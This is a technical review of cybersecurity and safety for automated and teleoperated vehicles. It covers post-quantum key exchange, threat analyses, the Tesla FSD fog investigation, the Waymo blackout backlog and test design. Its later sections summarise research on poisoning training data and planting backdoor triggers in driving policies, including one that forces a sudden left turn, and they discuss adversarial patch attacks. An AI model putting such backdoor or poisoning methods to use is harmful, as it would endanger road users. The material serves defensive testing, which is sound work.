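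*System-Level Optimization Beyond Cryptographic Kernels* (2026) explains that NIST published its first standards for quantum-resistant cryptography in 2024, and that one of them, FIPS 203, specifies ML-KEM, a method derived from CRYSTALS-Kyber. ML-KEM uses the module version of the problem, which is closely related to RLWE. In this version, s is a list of two, three or four polynomials with 256 numbers each, and a is a square grid of polynomials. Designers can raise the security level by adding polynomials. The module version also has less algebraic structure than RLWE, which leaves attackers less to exploit, though nobody has found a way to use the extra structure against well-chosen RLWE systems.

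The survey's recommendation is therefore reasonable for key agreement, but Emami and colleagues suggest RLWE key agreement as a way "to provide robust authentication", which it can't do by itself. Anyone can pick an s and send a b, so an attacker in the middle could agree one key with the vehicle and another with the operator, then read and change everything that passed between them. Authentication schemes built on RLWE, such as *PSAA* (2022) for space networks, rely on additional steps for the authentication. A developer today would do better to combine ML-KEM with a standard signature method such as ML-DSA, which is also lattice-based, than to design a new RLWE protocol.

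A stolen operator login is a more urgent threat to this link than a quantum computer because it would be much easier to use. An attacker can record encrypted video now and decrypt it years later with a quantum computer, which is a privacy problem, but forging a live command would require a working quantum computer during the session. Cars can stay on the road for 15 years or more, though, so manufacturers should at least make the cryptography replaceable by software update.

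### Time and message size

*Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) timed ML-KEM on a desktop processor, and *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026) timed it on a very small chip. The times below cover all three operations in a key exchange: creating the keys, locking the secret and unlocking it.

| Version | Public key | Reply | Desktop processor | Cortex-M0+ chip |
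|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 800 bytes | 768 bytes | 0.023 ms | 35.7 ms |
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes | 0.036 ms | 56.6 ms |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,568 bytes | 1,568 bytes | 0.050 ms | 85.7 ms |

*A Non-Invasive Cloud-Based Migration Strategy for Post-Quantum Cybersecurity in Smart HVAC Systems* (2026) measured a complete handshake, including signatures, on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer. The handshake took 2.48 ms with ML-KEM-768 and 2.10 ms with a classical method. A car at 50 km/h travels about 5 millimetres in the extra 0.38 ms.

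Connections that use ML-KEM can even be faster to set up than classical ones. *Testing TLS 1.3 PQC on constrained devices and microcontrollers* (2026) set up connections on small Pico W boards with TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. The best fully quantum-resistant combination of key agreement and signature methods took 197 ms, compared with 334 ms for a modern classical one. Because the signature methods differed, key agreement may not account for the whole difference. On a newer board, classical key exchange was faster than both larger versions of ML-KEM when used with the same signature method.

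None of these devices is a vehicle computer. The main computer in an automated car is much more powerful than a Raspberry Pi, but a car may do its cryptography on a separate security chip that is much slower. Even 85.7 ms would hardly matter, because the key exchange normally happens once per session.

Message size could matter more on a poor connection. With ML-KEM-768 and one 3,309-byte ML-DSA signature from each end, the handshake takes about 8,900 bytes, not counting certificates. It needs about eight packets, compared with two for a compact classical handshake. If the network loses 2% of packets, the chance of having to resend at least one is about 15%, compared with about 4% for the classical handshake. The delay is usually short, but a vehicle should open the session before it urgently needs help.

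### Protecting the video

Video takes up most of the link's capacity. Zhang, Mao and Feng (2026), in *Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks*, say that encrypting commands adds little overhead but that encrypting all the video could require a lot of computation and add delay. They instead put a small encrypted watermark into each frame, containing a random secret, a sequence number, the time and the vehicle's location. The control station can then detect old frames and measure each frame's delay. They ran the system during a real drive.

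The watermark helps detect a frozen or replayed picture, but it may not protect the picture itself. Its listed contents don't include a summary of the image, so an attacker might be able to keep the watermark and replace the rest of the frame. Watermarking may also save little computation compared with encrypting the video. A compressed video stream of 10 megabits a second is only 1.25 megabytes a second, while a modern processor with built-in encryption instructions can typically encrypt more than a gigabyte a second. Encrypting and authenticating the whole stream is probably the better choice for most automated vehicles.

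### Threat analyses and security tests

In a threat analysis, analysts list the parts of a system, work out how someone could attack each part and rank the attacks by likelihood and harm. The Volpe Center's *Managing Cybersecurity for Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes a US Department of Transportation analysis of a hypothetical system in which an operator sends waypoints to an automated truck, which still controls its own motion. The analysts found more than 90 threat scenarios and proposed 24 countermeasures, including stronger protection for operators' workstations.

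Affia-Jomants, Matulevičius and colleagues (2025), in *On Security Risk Management for Teleoperated Driving Systems*, identified 32 threats, including flaws in session management. An automated tool confirmed 18 of them and suggested three more. The researchers attribute the 14 misses mainly to the tool's limitations, but the three additions show that their own list was also incomplete. *Cybersecurity risk analysis of an automated driving system* (2023) found over 200 scenarios for a truck supervised from a control centre. These totals depend on how finely the analysts divide up the attacks, so they don't show which system is safer.

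*On The Road To Security Risk Management in Vehicle Teleoperation Scenarios* (Ndifuna, 2025) examines attacker-in-the-middle attacks and replayed 5G messages but excludes the workstation and the vehicle. A developer who relied on this analysis alone would protect the link but could overlook attacks on the workstation or the vehicle.

Published attack tests are rarer. *An adaptable security-by-design approach* (2023) reports penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, on an industrial prototype for remote monitoring and driving. The design held up against some of the risks identified in its threat analysis. This is better evidence than a list of countermeasures, but it covers only one prototype and some of the identified risks.

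### Attacks that cryptography can't stop

If malware controls the operator's workstation, it can send commands with valid signatures and fresh message numbers. It can also change the picture the operator sees after the software has decrypted it. A dishonest operator can do harm without any malware. Recording who gave each command helps investigators afterwards. Requiring a second person to approve unusual commands could prevent some attacks but would slow the response.

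Suppliers can be insiders too. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), an EU risk assessment, warns that a supplier with direct access to vehicles could bypass many of the controls that EU vehicle approval rules require. A government could also pressure a supplier to send a malicious software update, which vehicles would accept as genuine.

An attacker can jam the connection by drowning out the radio signal with noise, without knowing the cryptographic key. The vehicle can only notice that valid messages have stopped. Suppose a remotely driven car should receive ten messages a second and the network randomly loses 2% of them. If the car stops after three missing messages in a row, it will stop needlessly about every three and a half hours. Waiting for five reduces this to about once in a year of continuous driving, but the wait takes half a second, in which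 a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so needless stops would be more frequent.

*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) considers how to assess the risks of fallbacks used when the link to the remote operator fails. A car with no automation can do little except brake in its lane, and in fog the car behind may hit it. A more capable vehicle has better options. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if no operator answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck will carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. In either case, a jammer can still take vehicles out of service.

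A genuine video feed can also show a deceptive scene. Suppose somebody in a high-visibility jacket puts out cones and waves traffic onto a closed road. The car sends a request for help, the encrypted video arrives intact, and an authenticated operator tells the car to follow the diversion.

### Limits on what a remote command may do

A vehicle can reduce the harm from all these attacks by limiting the remote input it accepts. Interiano says that Aurora's operators can't steer, brake or accelerate a truck, and that the truck follows advice only if it can do so safely. According to May Mobility's reply to the same US Senate inquiry, its driverless vehicles can reject, adjust or delay an operator's suggestion, and the company requires two-way TLS authentication. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo's ordinary remote staff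 only give advice, but that a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle. These descriptions come from the companies, not from independent tests.

A speed limit on remotely commanded movement is a simple safeguard. With half a second to react and hard braking, a car stops in about 2 metres from 10 km/h and 21 metres from 50 km/h. The car's own sensors therefore need a much shorter clear view to prevent a collision at the lower speed. The vehicle can also reject commands to leave its approved area, and the control centre can limit how many vehicles receive advice from one workstation at a time.

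Allowing only the vehicle to open a session also prevents malware on an operator's workstation from connecting to a vehicle until one requests help. However, an attacker's accomplice at the roadside could trigger a request by interfering with a sensor, and thick fog could trigger many at once.

Remote driving allows fewer checks because the operator does most of the perception and planning. In *A Physics-Informed Context-Aware Approach for Anomaly Detection in Tele-driving Operations*, Ghosh, Zaboli and colleagues (2024) propose two checks to detect false steering commands that attackers insert when delivery vehicles are driven remotely. One compares each turn with the planned route and its expected time. The other uses a neural network to estimate which kind of turn the vehicle's motion most resembles, and raises an alarm if this differs from the expected turn. The researchers used recordings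 of 215 real turns to generate data from simulated vehicles, and describe their results as preliminary.

These checks could catch a right turn where the route goes left, but they could easily miss a left turn that is slightly too wide, which might be enough to hit an oncoming car. The route check also raises no alarm during a temporary disruption on the route. This prevents false alarms at genuine diversions, but an attacker could wait for a diversion or stage one.

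Bad advice can also do harm after the session ends. Interiano says Aurora reviews recorded sessions to improve its product. If a developer trains a model on such recordings, the model could learn a hijacker's commands as examples of good driving. Provenance records would help with this too, if they identify the operator and workstation behind each session.

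## What the records of deployed vehicles show

The best-documented failures in this section involved no known attacker. In one group of crashes, glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras of Teslas that drivers were supposed to be supervising. In San Francisco, Waymo's driverless taxis sent requests for human help faster than people could answer them. Regulators' files and company filings describe both in some detail, but much of the data comes from the companies.

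### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene. FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating this software in October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The case was apparently still open in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

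The main findings are in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage. NHTSA counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports that six other crashes are under review.

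Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

Tesla has also said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the problem of glare. If this means the software reads the camera's raw measurements, it could recover detail that ordinary image processing throws away, but not detail from a saturated pixel. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had introduced the update or which cars had it.

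### A quieter warning

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from NHTSA to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers.

There could be a good reason for silencing the chime if it often sounded for nothing. But a driver will notice a silent alert only by looking at the screen, and a careful driver in fog is watching the road.

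NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency also asks Tesla whether 15 public statements are accurate. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed this would have little reason to take over in poor visibility.

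NHTSA also wants to know what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused FSD to miss more real hazards. Reducing false alarms usually increases the number of missed hazards.

NHTSA has also asked for emails and test records related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of using cameras alone. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it doesn't show what any test found.

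Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces Tesla's release notes for a version that reached its first users in November. According to Tesla, camera-based attention monitoring now works more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, but is less strict in the faster driving profiles. Tesla also claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. Less attentive drivers could account for part of that change, as with any intervention rate.

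### Nine crashes in how many miles?

Nobody can calculate a crash rate from the public file because it doesn't include the number of miles FSD drove in reduced visibility. The 3.2 million vehicles are those equipped with FSD, and many of their owners may rarely use it. Nine crashes would be one every 1.1 million miles if FSD had driven 10 million miles in those conditions, but one every 111 million if it had driven a billion. Judging FSD fairly would also require the crash rate for people driving themselves in the same conditions.

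Even with complete reporting, a count of nine crashes is imprecise. Because of random variation, the system's expected count could be anywhere from about 4 to 17 (at 95% confidence).

Reporting was probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. A company that doesn't label its crash recordings by visibility will have trouble finding crashes in fog, both for a regulator and for its own training data.

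In a July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. These figures would help, but NHTSA didn't ask Tesla to separate foggy miles from clear ones, so somebody would still have to match the mileage to weather records. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, and the company may ask NHTSA to keep parts of them confidential.

It can also be hard to establish whether FSD was on. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not independently confirmed this. The car's data logs could show whether it was on. NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time from 15 seconds before it, even if the system handed control to the driver at the last moment.

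### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it may go and waits for the answer.

The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the city's response in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and the mayor's text messages, published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

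| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark traffic lights |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
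| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher asks Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear |

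Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, which is at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. It also describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars, since each car stopped about twice on average. Waymo says that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

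The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. SFMTA considers these figures an undercount, because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers moved its cars, while the city had documented at least four in which they moved driverless cars. SFMTA also acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effect of the stopped cars from that of the power cut.

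Most of the city's reports came after the ride service was suspended, because cars already on the road still had to get through dark junctions or find somewhere to park. Although a stopped car is in little danger at a quiet kerb, it can hold up an ambulance if it stops in a junction.

### How the requests piled up

Waymo confirmed the backlog three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company wrote that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in confirmation requests had delayed replies and added to congestion.

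A modest surge in requests can cause long delays. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to a company letter described in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each car normally asked for help once an hour and each answer took one minute, the assistants would receive 50 requests a minute and could answer 70.

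Suppose the 829 cars in the blackout request help every 15 minutes instead. The total rises to about 91 requests a minute, so the queue grows by about 21 a minute. After 15 minutes, more than 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes over four minutes to answer. The queue would actually grow a little more slowly, because a waiting car makes no new requests. The request rates and answer time are invented, since Waymo hasn't published the real ones. But any system designed for independent requests is vulnerable to an event that affects hundreds of cars at once, as thick fog over a whole city could.

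Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if an assistant handles each car separately.

Waymo's emergency hotline, also staffed by people, was overloaded at the same time. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had failed before, on 8 June 2025, when five calls totalling 38 minutes brought no effective response and the mayor had to text the company.

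Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This seems mostly right, because the cars could handle most dark junctions and the confirmation checks came from a cautious rule Waymo introduced when its fleet was smaller.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives another cause: the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with the company. Waymo's filing doesn't mention this. Some cars may well have lost their connection, and extra assistants wouldn't help a car that can't reach them, but a surge of incoming requests means many others were still connected.

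### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the commission that it had added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and ask for fewer confirmations. In the example above, halving the requests from the 829 cars would reduce the total to about 64 a minute, and no queue would form. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company also described extra training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

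The blackout marker removes human checks, so its safety depends on how safely the cars cross dark junctions on their own. The 7,000 successful crossings are encouraging, but an assistant may have confirmed some of them.

Outsiders also have little data for checking the changes. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo first declined to give the number of stoppages, citing trade secrets. It disclosed the number three weeks later but kept its claim to confidentiality. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, so together they lasted at least 53 hours, but the city has no access to their actual lengths or locations. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

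### Further stoppages in 2026

Stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Independence Day celebrations on 4 July 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The mayor then asked California for new standards for major events and emergencies. In *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, Barmann (2026) says the cars made an existing traffic problem worse. As in December, it is therefore hard to tell how much of the jam the cars caused.

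The July jams matter because they came after Waymo had made its changes. A blackout marker can't help when a crowd causes the jam and the traffic lights are working.

On 17 November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo said the order followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

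### What Waymo and Tesla told the Senate

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told the US Senate's commerce committee on 4 February 2026 that remote workers give guidance but don't drive the cars. Under questioning from Senator Edward Markey, he confirmed that some of them work in the Philippines but had no precise figures, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help*.

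Waymo gave more detail in a letter two weeks later. According to a Reuters report in Business Day, it has two assistance centres in the United States, in Arizona and Michigan, and two in the Philippines. The assistants respond when a car sends a request, usually within seconds, but don't watch the cars continuously. The car may reject their advice. A US-based team can move a stopped car, but only at 3 km/h and for a short distance, and Waymo said that this had never happened outside training.

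Of the seven companies that Markey questioned, only Tesla said its remote staff can drive a car directly, at up to 16 km/h, according to Pixel Envy's *Autonomous Car Companies Will Not Tell U.S. Senator*. With a half-second reaction time and hard braking, a car stops in about half a metre from 3 km/h and in just under 4 metres from 16 km/h. Both speeds are low, but an error at Tesla's limit could still injure a pedestrian.

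Markey called the use of overseas operators "completely unacceptable". NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines* reports his arguments that the operators' information could be out of date, that the operators might not have US driving licences, and that the arrangement could create cybersecurity vulnerabilities. He also objects to jobs moving abroad. Waymo replied that the workers hold driving licences, learn local US traffic rules, and undergo background checks and drug screening. Axios reports that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote operators overseas.

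Delay is a fairly weak objection to remote advice. Manila is about 11,200 km from San Francisco, so a signal in optical fibre needs at least 0.11 seconds for the round trip. Real networks take longer, but a waiting car can tolerate that.

The security objection is harder to dismiss. A background check makes a dishonest employee less likely, but it can't stop malware on an employee's computer. The risk depends mainly on who can access the workstations and what a false instruction could make a car do. The same is true of the centres in Arizona and Michigan, but a foreign centre adds another legal system and possibly other suppliers.

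None of the seven companies told Markey how often its cars need help. According to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*, Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential, and Tesla didn't answer the question. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether 70 people are enough for 3,000 cars. If each request took a minute to answer, 70 people could easily handle one request per car per day, but not one every half hour.

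### What an attack would look like in these records

In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep through its mobile connection while a journalist was driving it, and the manufacturer recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The attack was a planned demonstration on a car that did not learn from its drivers.

In their accounts of the Tesla crashes and the stoppages, NHTSA and Waymo attribute nothing to an intruder. This is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because these records would probably not reveal most of them. If somebody altered a road sign and the driver braked in time, there would be no crash to report. If a poisoned model failed to recognise a lorry in fog, the crash would look like the nine that NHTSA is already investigating. Similarly, a car that someone had deliberately confused would be counted with the other cars that couldn't proceed.

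NHTSA's July letter to Tesla shows how an investigation could miss tampering with training data. The agency asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train its detection software, when it changed the dataset and how often the software was wrong. It also asks for ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the warning. These requests are sensible for investigating poor performance, but none of the letter's 24 requests is specifically about whether anyone tampered with the data. If someone had poisoned 1% of the fog examples, a random ten would include a poisoned one only about 10% of the time, and the investigator would still have to recognise it.

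These records therefore can't show whether anyone has attacked the training data or human feedback of a deployed driving system. An investigator would need provenance records for each dataset, which the companies hold.

Cars are learning more from their owners. In Tesla's November release, the navigation software learns from the routes drivers across the fleet prefer, at first only for the start and end of a trip. An attacker who could submit enough false route choices might teach cars a bad approach to a particular building. Bad weather could also mislead the software. If drivers avoid a flooded street for a week, the software might keep avoiding it after the water has gone, unless the training data include the reason for the detour.

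## Designing tests that combine conditions, attacks and people

Tests of Waymo's cars alone, or of one assistant helping one car, would probably not have revealed the backlog of requests that built up during the San Francisco power cut.

Developers can look for such failures in stages, starting with the cheapest and safest tests.

| Stage | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
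| Threat analysis | Parts of the system that nobody has protected | Attacks that nobody has thought of |
| Data checks before training | Bad labels, altered files, too little fog | Triggers that look like ordinary traffic |
| Simulation | Bad decisions in thousands of dangerous situations | Anything the simulator gets wrong about sensors, roads or people |
| Hardware-in-the-loop tests | Software that is too slow or unstable on the car's own computer | Real dirt, fog and glare on a sensor |
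| Closed-track tests | Problems with real sensors, tyres and brakes | Most of the variety of public roads |
| Trials with drivers and operators | People who respond late, wrongly or not at all | Habits that people form over months of use |
| Limited release | Everyday situations that the earlier tests left out | Rare failures and unused backdoors |
| Monitoring and rollback | Failures that spread after release | Harm done before anyone notices |

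### Checks before training

The threat analysis supplies the list of attacks to test. For each attack, the analysts should write down what the attacker needs access to, who might notice the attack and which later test covers it, so that an attack without a test is easy to spot. The list will never be complete, so the developer should review it after every incident and every change to the sensors or the remote link.

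Before training, a program can count the examples of each weather condition and check that nobody has altered the files. People can audit the annotators and inspect a sample of the data in the form the network will receive. A poisoned recording can still pass these checks if its trigger looks like normal driving. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) used a coordinated movement by several nearby vehicles as the trigger to make a poisoned policy turn suddenly left. With 10% of the data poisoned, the backdoor still worked in simulated fog and rain.

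The simulated fog was mild. The researchers removed 5% of the lidar points at random, whereas real fog weakens distant echoes most. They simulated rain by making the road more slippery.

### Simulated attacks with a driver and automatic brakes

Few published tests combine an attack, a road condition and a driver. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) combined all three in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, which tested OpenPilot, a widely used system, in the MetaDrive simulator. They added errors to OpenPilot's outputs to imitate the effect of misleading patches on the road or the car ahead. A distance attack changed the estimated gap to the car ahead by 10 to 38 metres, and a steering attack changed the planned curve by 3%.

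The simulated driver followed fixed rules, such as braking 2.5 seconds after a collision warning. Without a driver or any safety system, every attacked drive ended in a collision or a lane departure. The table shows how often different safeguards prevented these outcomes. "Command limits" are software that blocks commands outside a safe range.

| Safeguards | Distance attack | Steering attack | Both attacks |
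|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, command limits and automatic brakes with their own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |
| Automatic brakes with their own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Automatic brakes using the attacked data | 19% | 40% | 26% |

In the distance attack, automatic brakes prevented every accident when they had their own sensor, but only 19% when they used the attacked data. Testing the brakes alone with correct data would not reveal this difference.

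The results in the last column, for both attacks at once, are more surprising. The driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver with automatic brakes prevented only about half. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the brakes overriding the driver, but the command limits may have caused it instead. Every version with a driver and automatic brakes also had these limits. The driver with the limits but no automatic brakes prevented only 38%, and adding the brakes raised that figure. A test with the driver and brakes but no limits would help to settle the question.

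Chen and colleagues also reduced the road's grip by 75%, roughly to the level of ice. When the safeguards were the driver, the command limits and brakes that used the attacked data, the share of accidents prevented under the steering attack fell from 47% to 18%. They could not test fog, because MetaDrive has no direct weather setting and other lighting tools made OpenPilot drive worse even without an attack. The simulated driver therefore had a clear view of the slippery road.

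Attack tests also need matching runs without the attack. OpenPilot had accidents in 12 of 120 such runs, and ten of those were in a scenario where the car ahead suddenly braked to a stop. A tester who ran only the attacked version of that scenario would blame the attacker for crashes that OpenPilot causes by itself.

Other tools cover more attacks but leave out the driver. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) presents open-source software that simulates attacks on lidar, satellite positioning and messages between vehicles. *ATLAS* (2026) adds lidar spoofing to recordings of real drives and tests detectors that use one lidar scan, several scans, or lidar and camera data together.

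*Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025) sorted road photographs by weather, scene and time of day, then simulated electromagnetic interference with the camera. On snowy images, one model's score fell from 0.808 without interference to 0.322 with the most severe kind. Another score for the same model fell only from 0.886 to 0.759, so the choice of score strongly affects how serious the attack looks.

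Testers can also skip checking whether an attack fools the sensors. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) assumes that the defences in the perception software have failed and examines whether the safety controller can still keep the car safe. This is useful because the controller must handle any attack that gets past the defences, even if they work 99% of the time.

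### Searching for failures automatically

People who write test scenarios by hand will mostly write the ones they can imagine. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) describes two ways to have a program choose the scenarios instead. The program can work through combinations or random samples, or it can use each result to choose a more promising next test.

*AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the second approach. A language model describes a type of accident, such as a collision while the tested car moves into the left lane, then writes six reward formulas for training other cars to provoke it. A person watches the results and picks the best formula. The program then uses the Bradley-Terry model to learn an extra reward from pairs of recorded drives. This reward favours accidents of the right type in which the tested car was at fault, since any car will crash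 if another one rams it. In one example, the extra reward raised the share of suitable accidents from 37% to 89%.

The trained cars provoked a left-lane-change accident in every test drive against one motorway policy, compared with 34% of drives for an older method. At roundabouts, their accident rate never exceeded 25%, and the older method did better in 4 of 18 comparisons. AED also found more types of accident, partly because Qiu and colleagues gave it a separate reward for each type they counted.

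These percentages aren't estimates of the risk on a real road, where other drivers are rarely trying to cause a crash. AED changes only the behaviour of nearby cars. In principle, the same kind of search could also vary fog density, the position of a phantom obstacle and the delay in an operator's video, but it would take much longer.

### Thirty tests or 120?

Suppose a developer wants to test six conditions, five attacks and four human roles, which make 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 combinations. The table shows a plan with only 30 tests. Each cell gives the human role for one condition and one attack.

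| Condition | Phantom obstacle | Hidden obstacle | Altered sign | False satellite position | False steering command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Driver watching | Driver reading | Remote assistant | Remote driver | Driver watching |
| Fog | Driver reading | Remote assistant | Remote driver | Driver watching | Driver reading |
| Heavy rain | Remote assistant | Remote driver | Driver watching | Driver reading | Remote assistant |
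| Snow | Remote driver | Driver watching | Driver reading | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
| Low sun | Driver watching | Driver reading | Remote assistant | Remote driver | Driver watching |
| Darkness | Driver reading | Remote assistant | Remote driver | Driver watching | Driver reading |

The plan covers every pair. Every condition appears with every attack and every role, and every attack appears with every role. No smaller plan could do this, because the conditions and attacks alone make 30 pairs.

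Suppose a phantom obstacle stops the car in fog. The remote assistant sees only grey and can't confirm that the road is empty, so the car stays in its lane until another vehicle hits it. In clear weather, the assistant would see the empty road. A driver in the car could take over and move it. The plan tests fog with a phantom, fog with an assistant, and a phantom with an assistant, but never all three together. It runs 30 of the 120 combinations, so it would miss any failure that occurs only in one of the other 90.

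*WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a coverage score that adds up the single categories and the pairs that a set of tests covers. Such a score would give the plan 100% despite this gap.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* explains that one or two factors cause most software failures, but warns that testing every pair is not enough. In a bulletin, NIST (2016) reported that its researchers knew of no failure involving more than six factors. With only three factors, covering every three-way combination means running all 120 combinations. Adding three road types, three speeds and three levels of traffic would raise the total to 3,240, but a plan that covers every three-way combination could still need as few as 120 tests.

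Neural networks seem to fail on combinations. In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), a network detected a pedestrian but missed a white car. When the researchers changed only the type of car, the network detected the car but missed the pedestrian. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a tool that found many failures in Apollo by testing combinations.

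The advantage over random testing is less certain. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) planted seven faults in a simple simulated car. Road maps chosen for coverage revealed 5.05 of them on average, compared with 4.50 for random maps, but the researchers did not consider this difference significant in practice. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a criticism that combinatorial methods offer no systematic way to decide how much coverage is meaningful.

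Testing only in the worst weather may not show how well an attack can work. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a slippery road is never less demanding than one with more grip, but an attack can work better in good weather, as one of Burbano and colleagues' misleading signs did.

### What 300 clean runs can show

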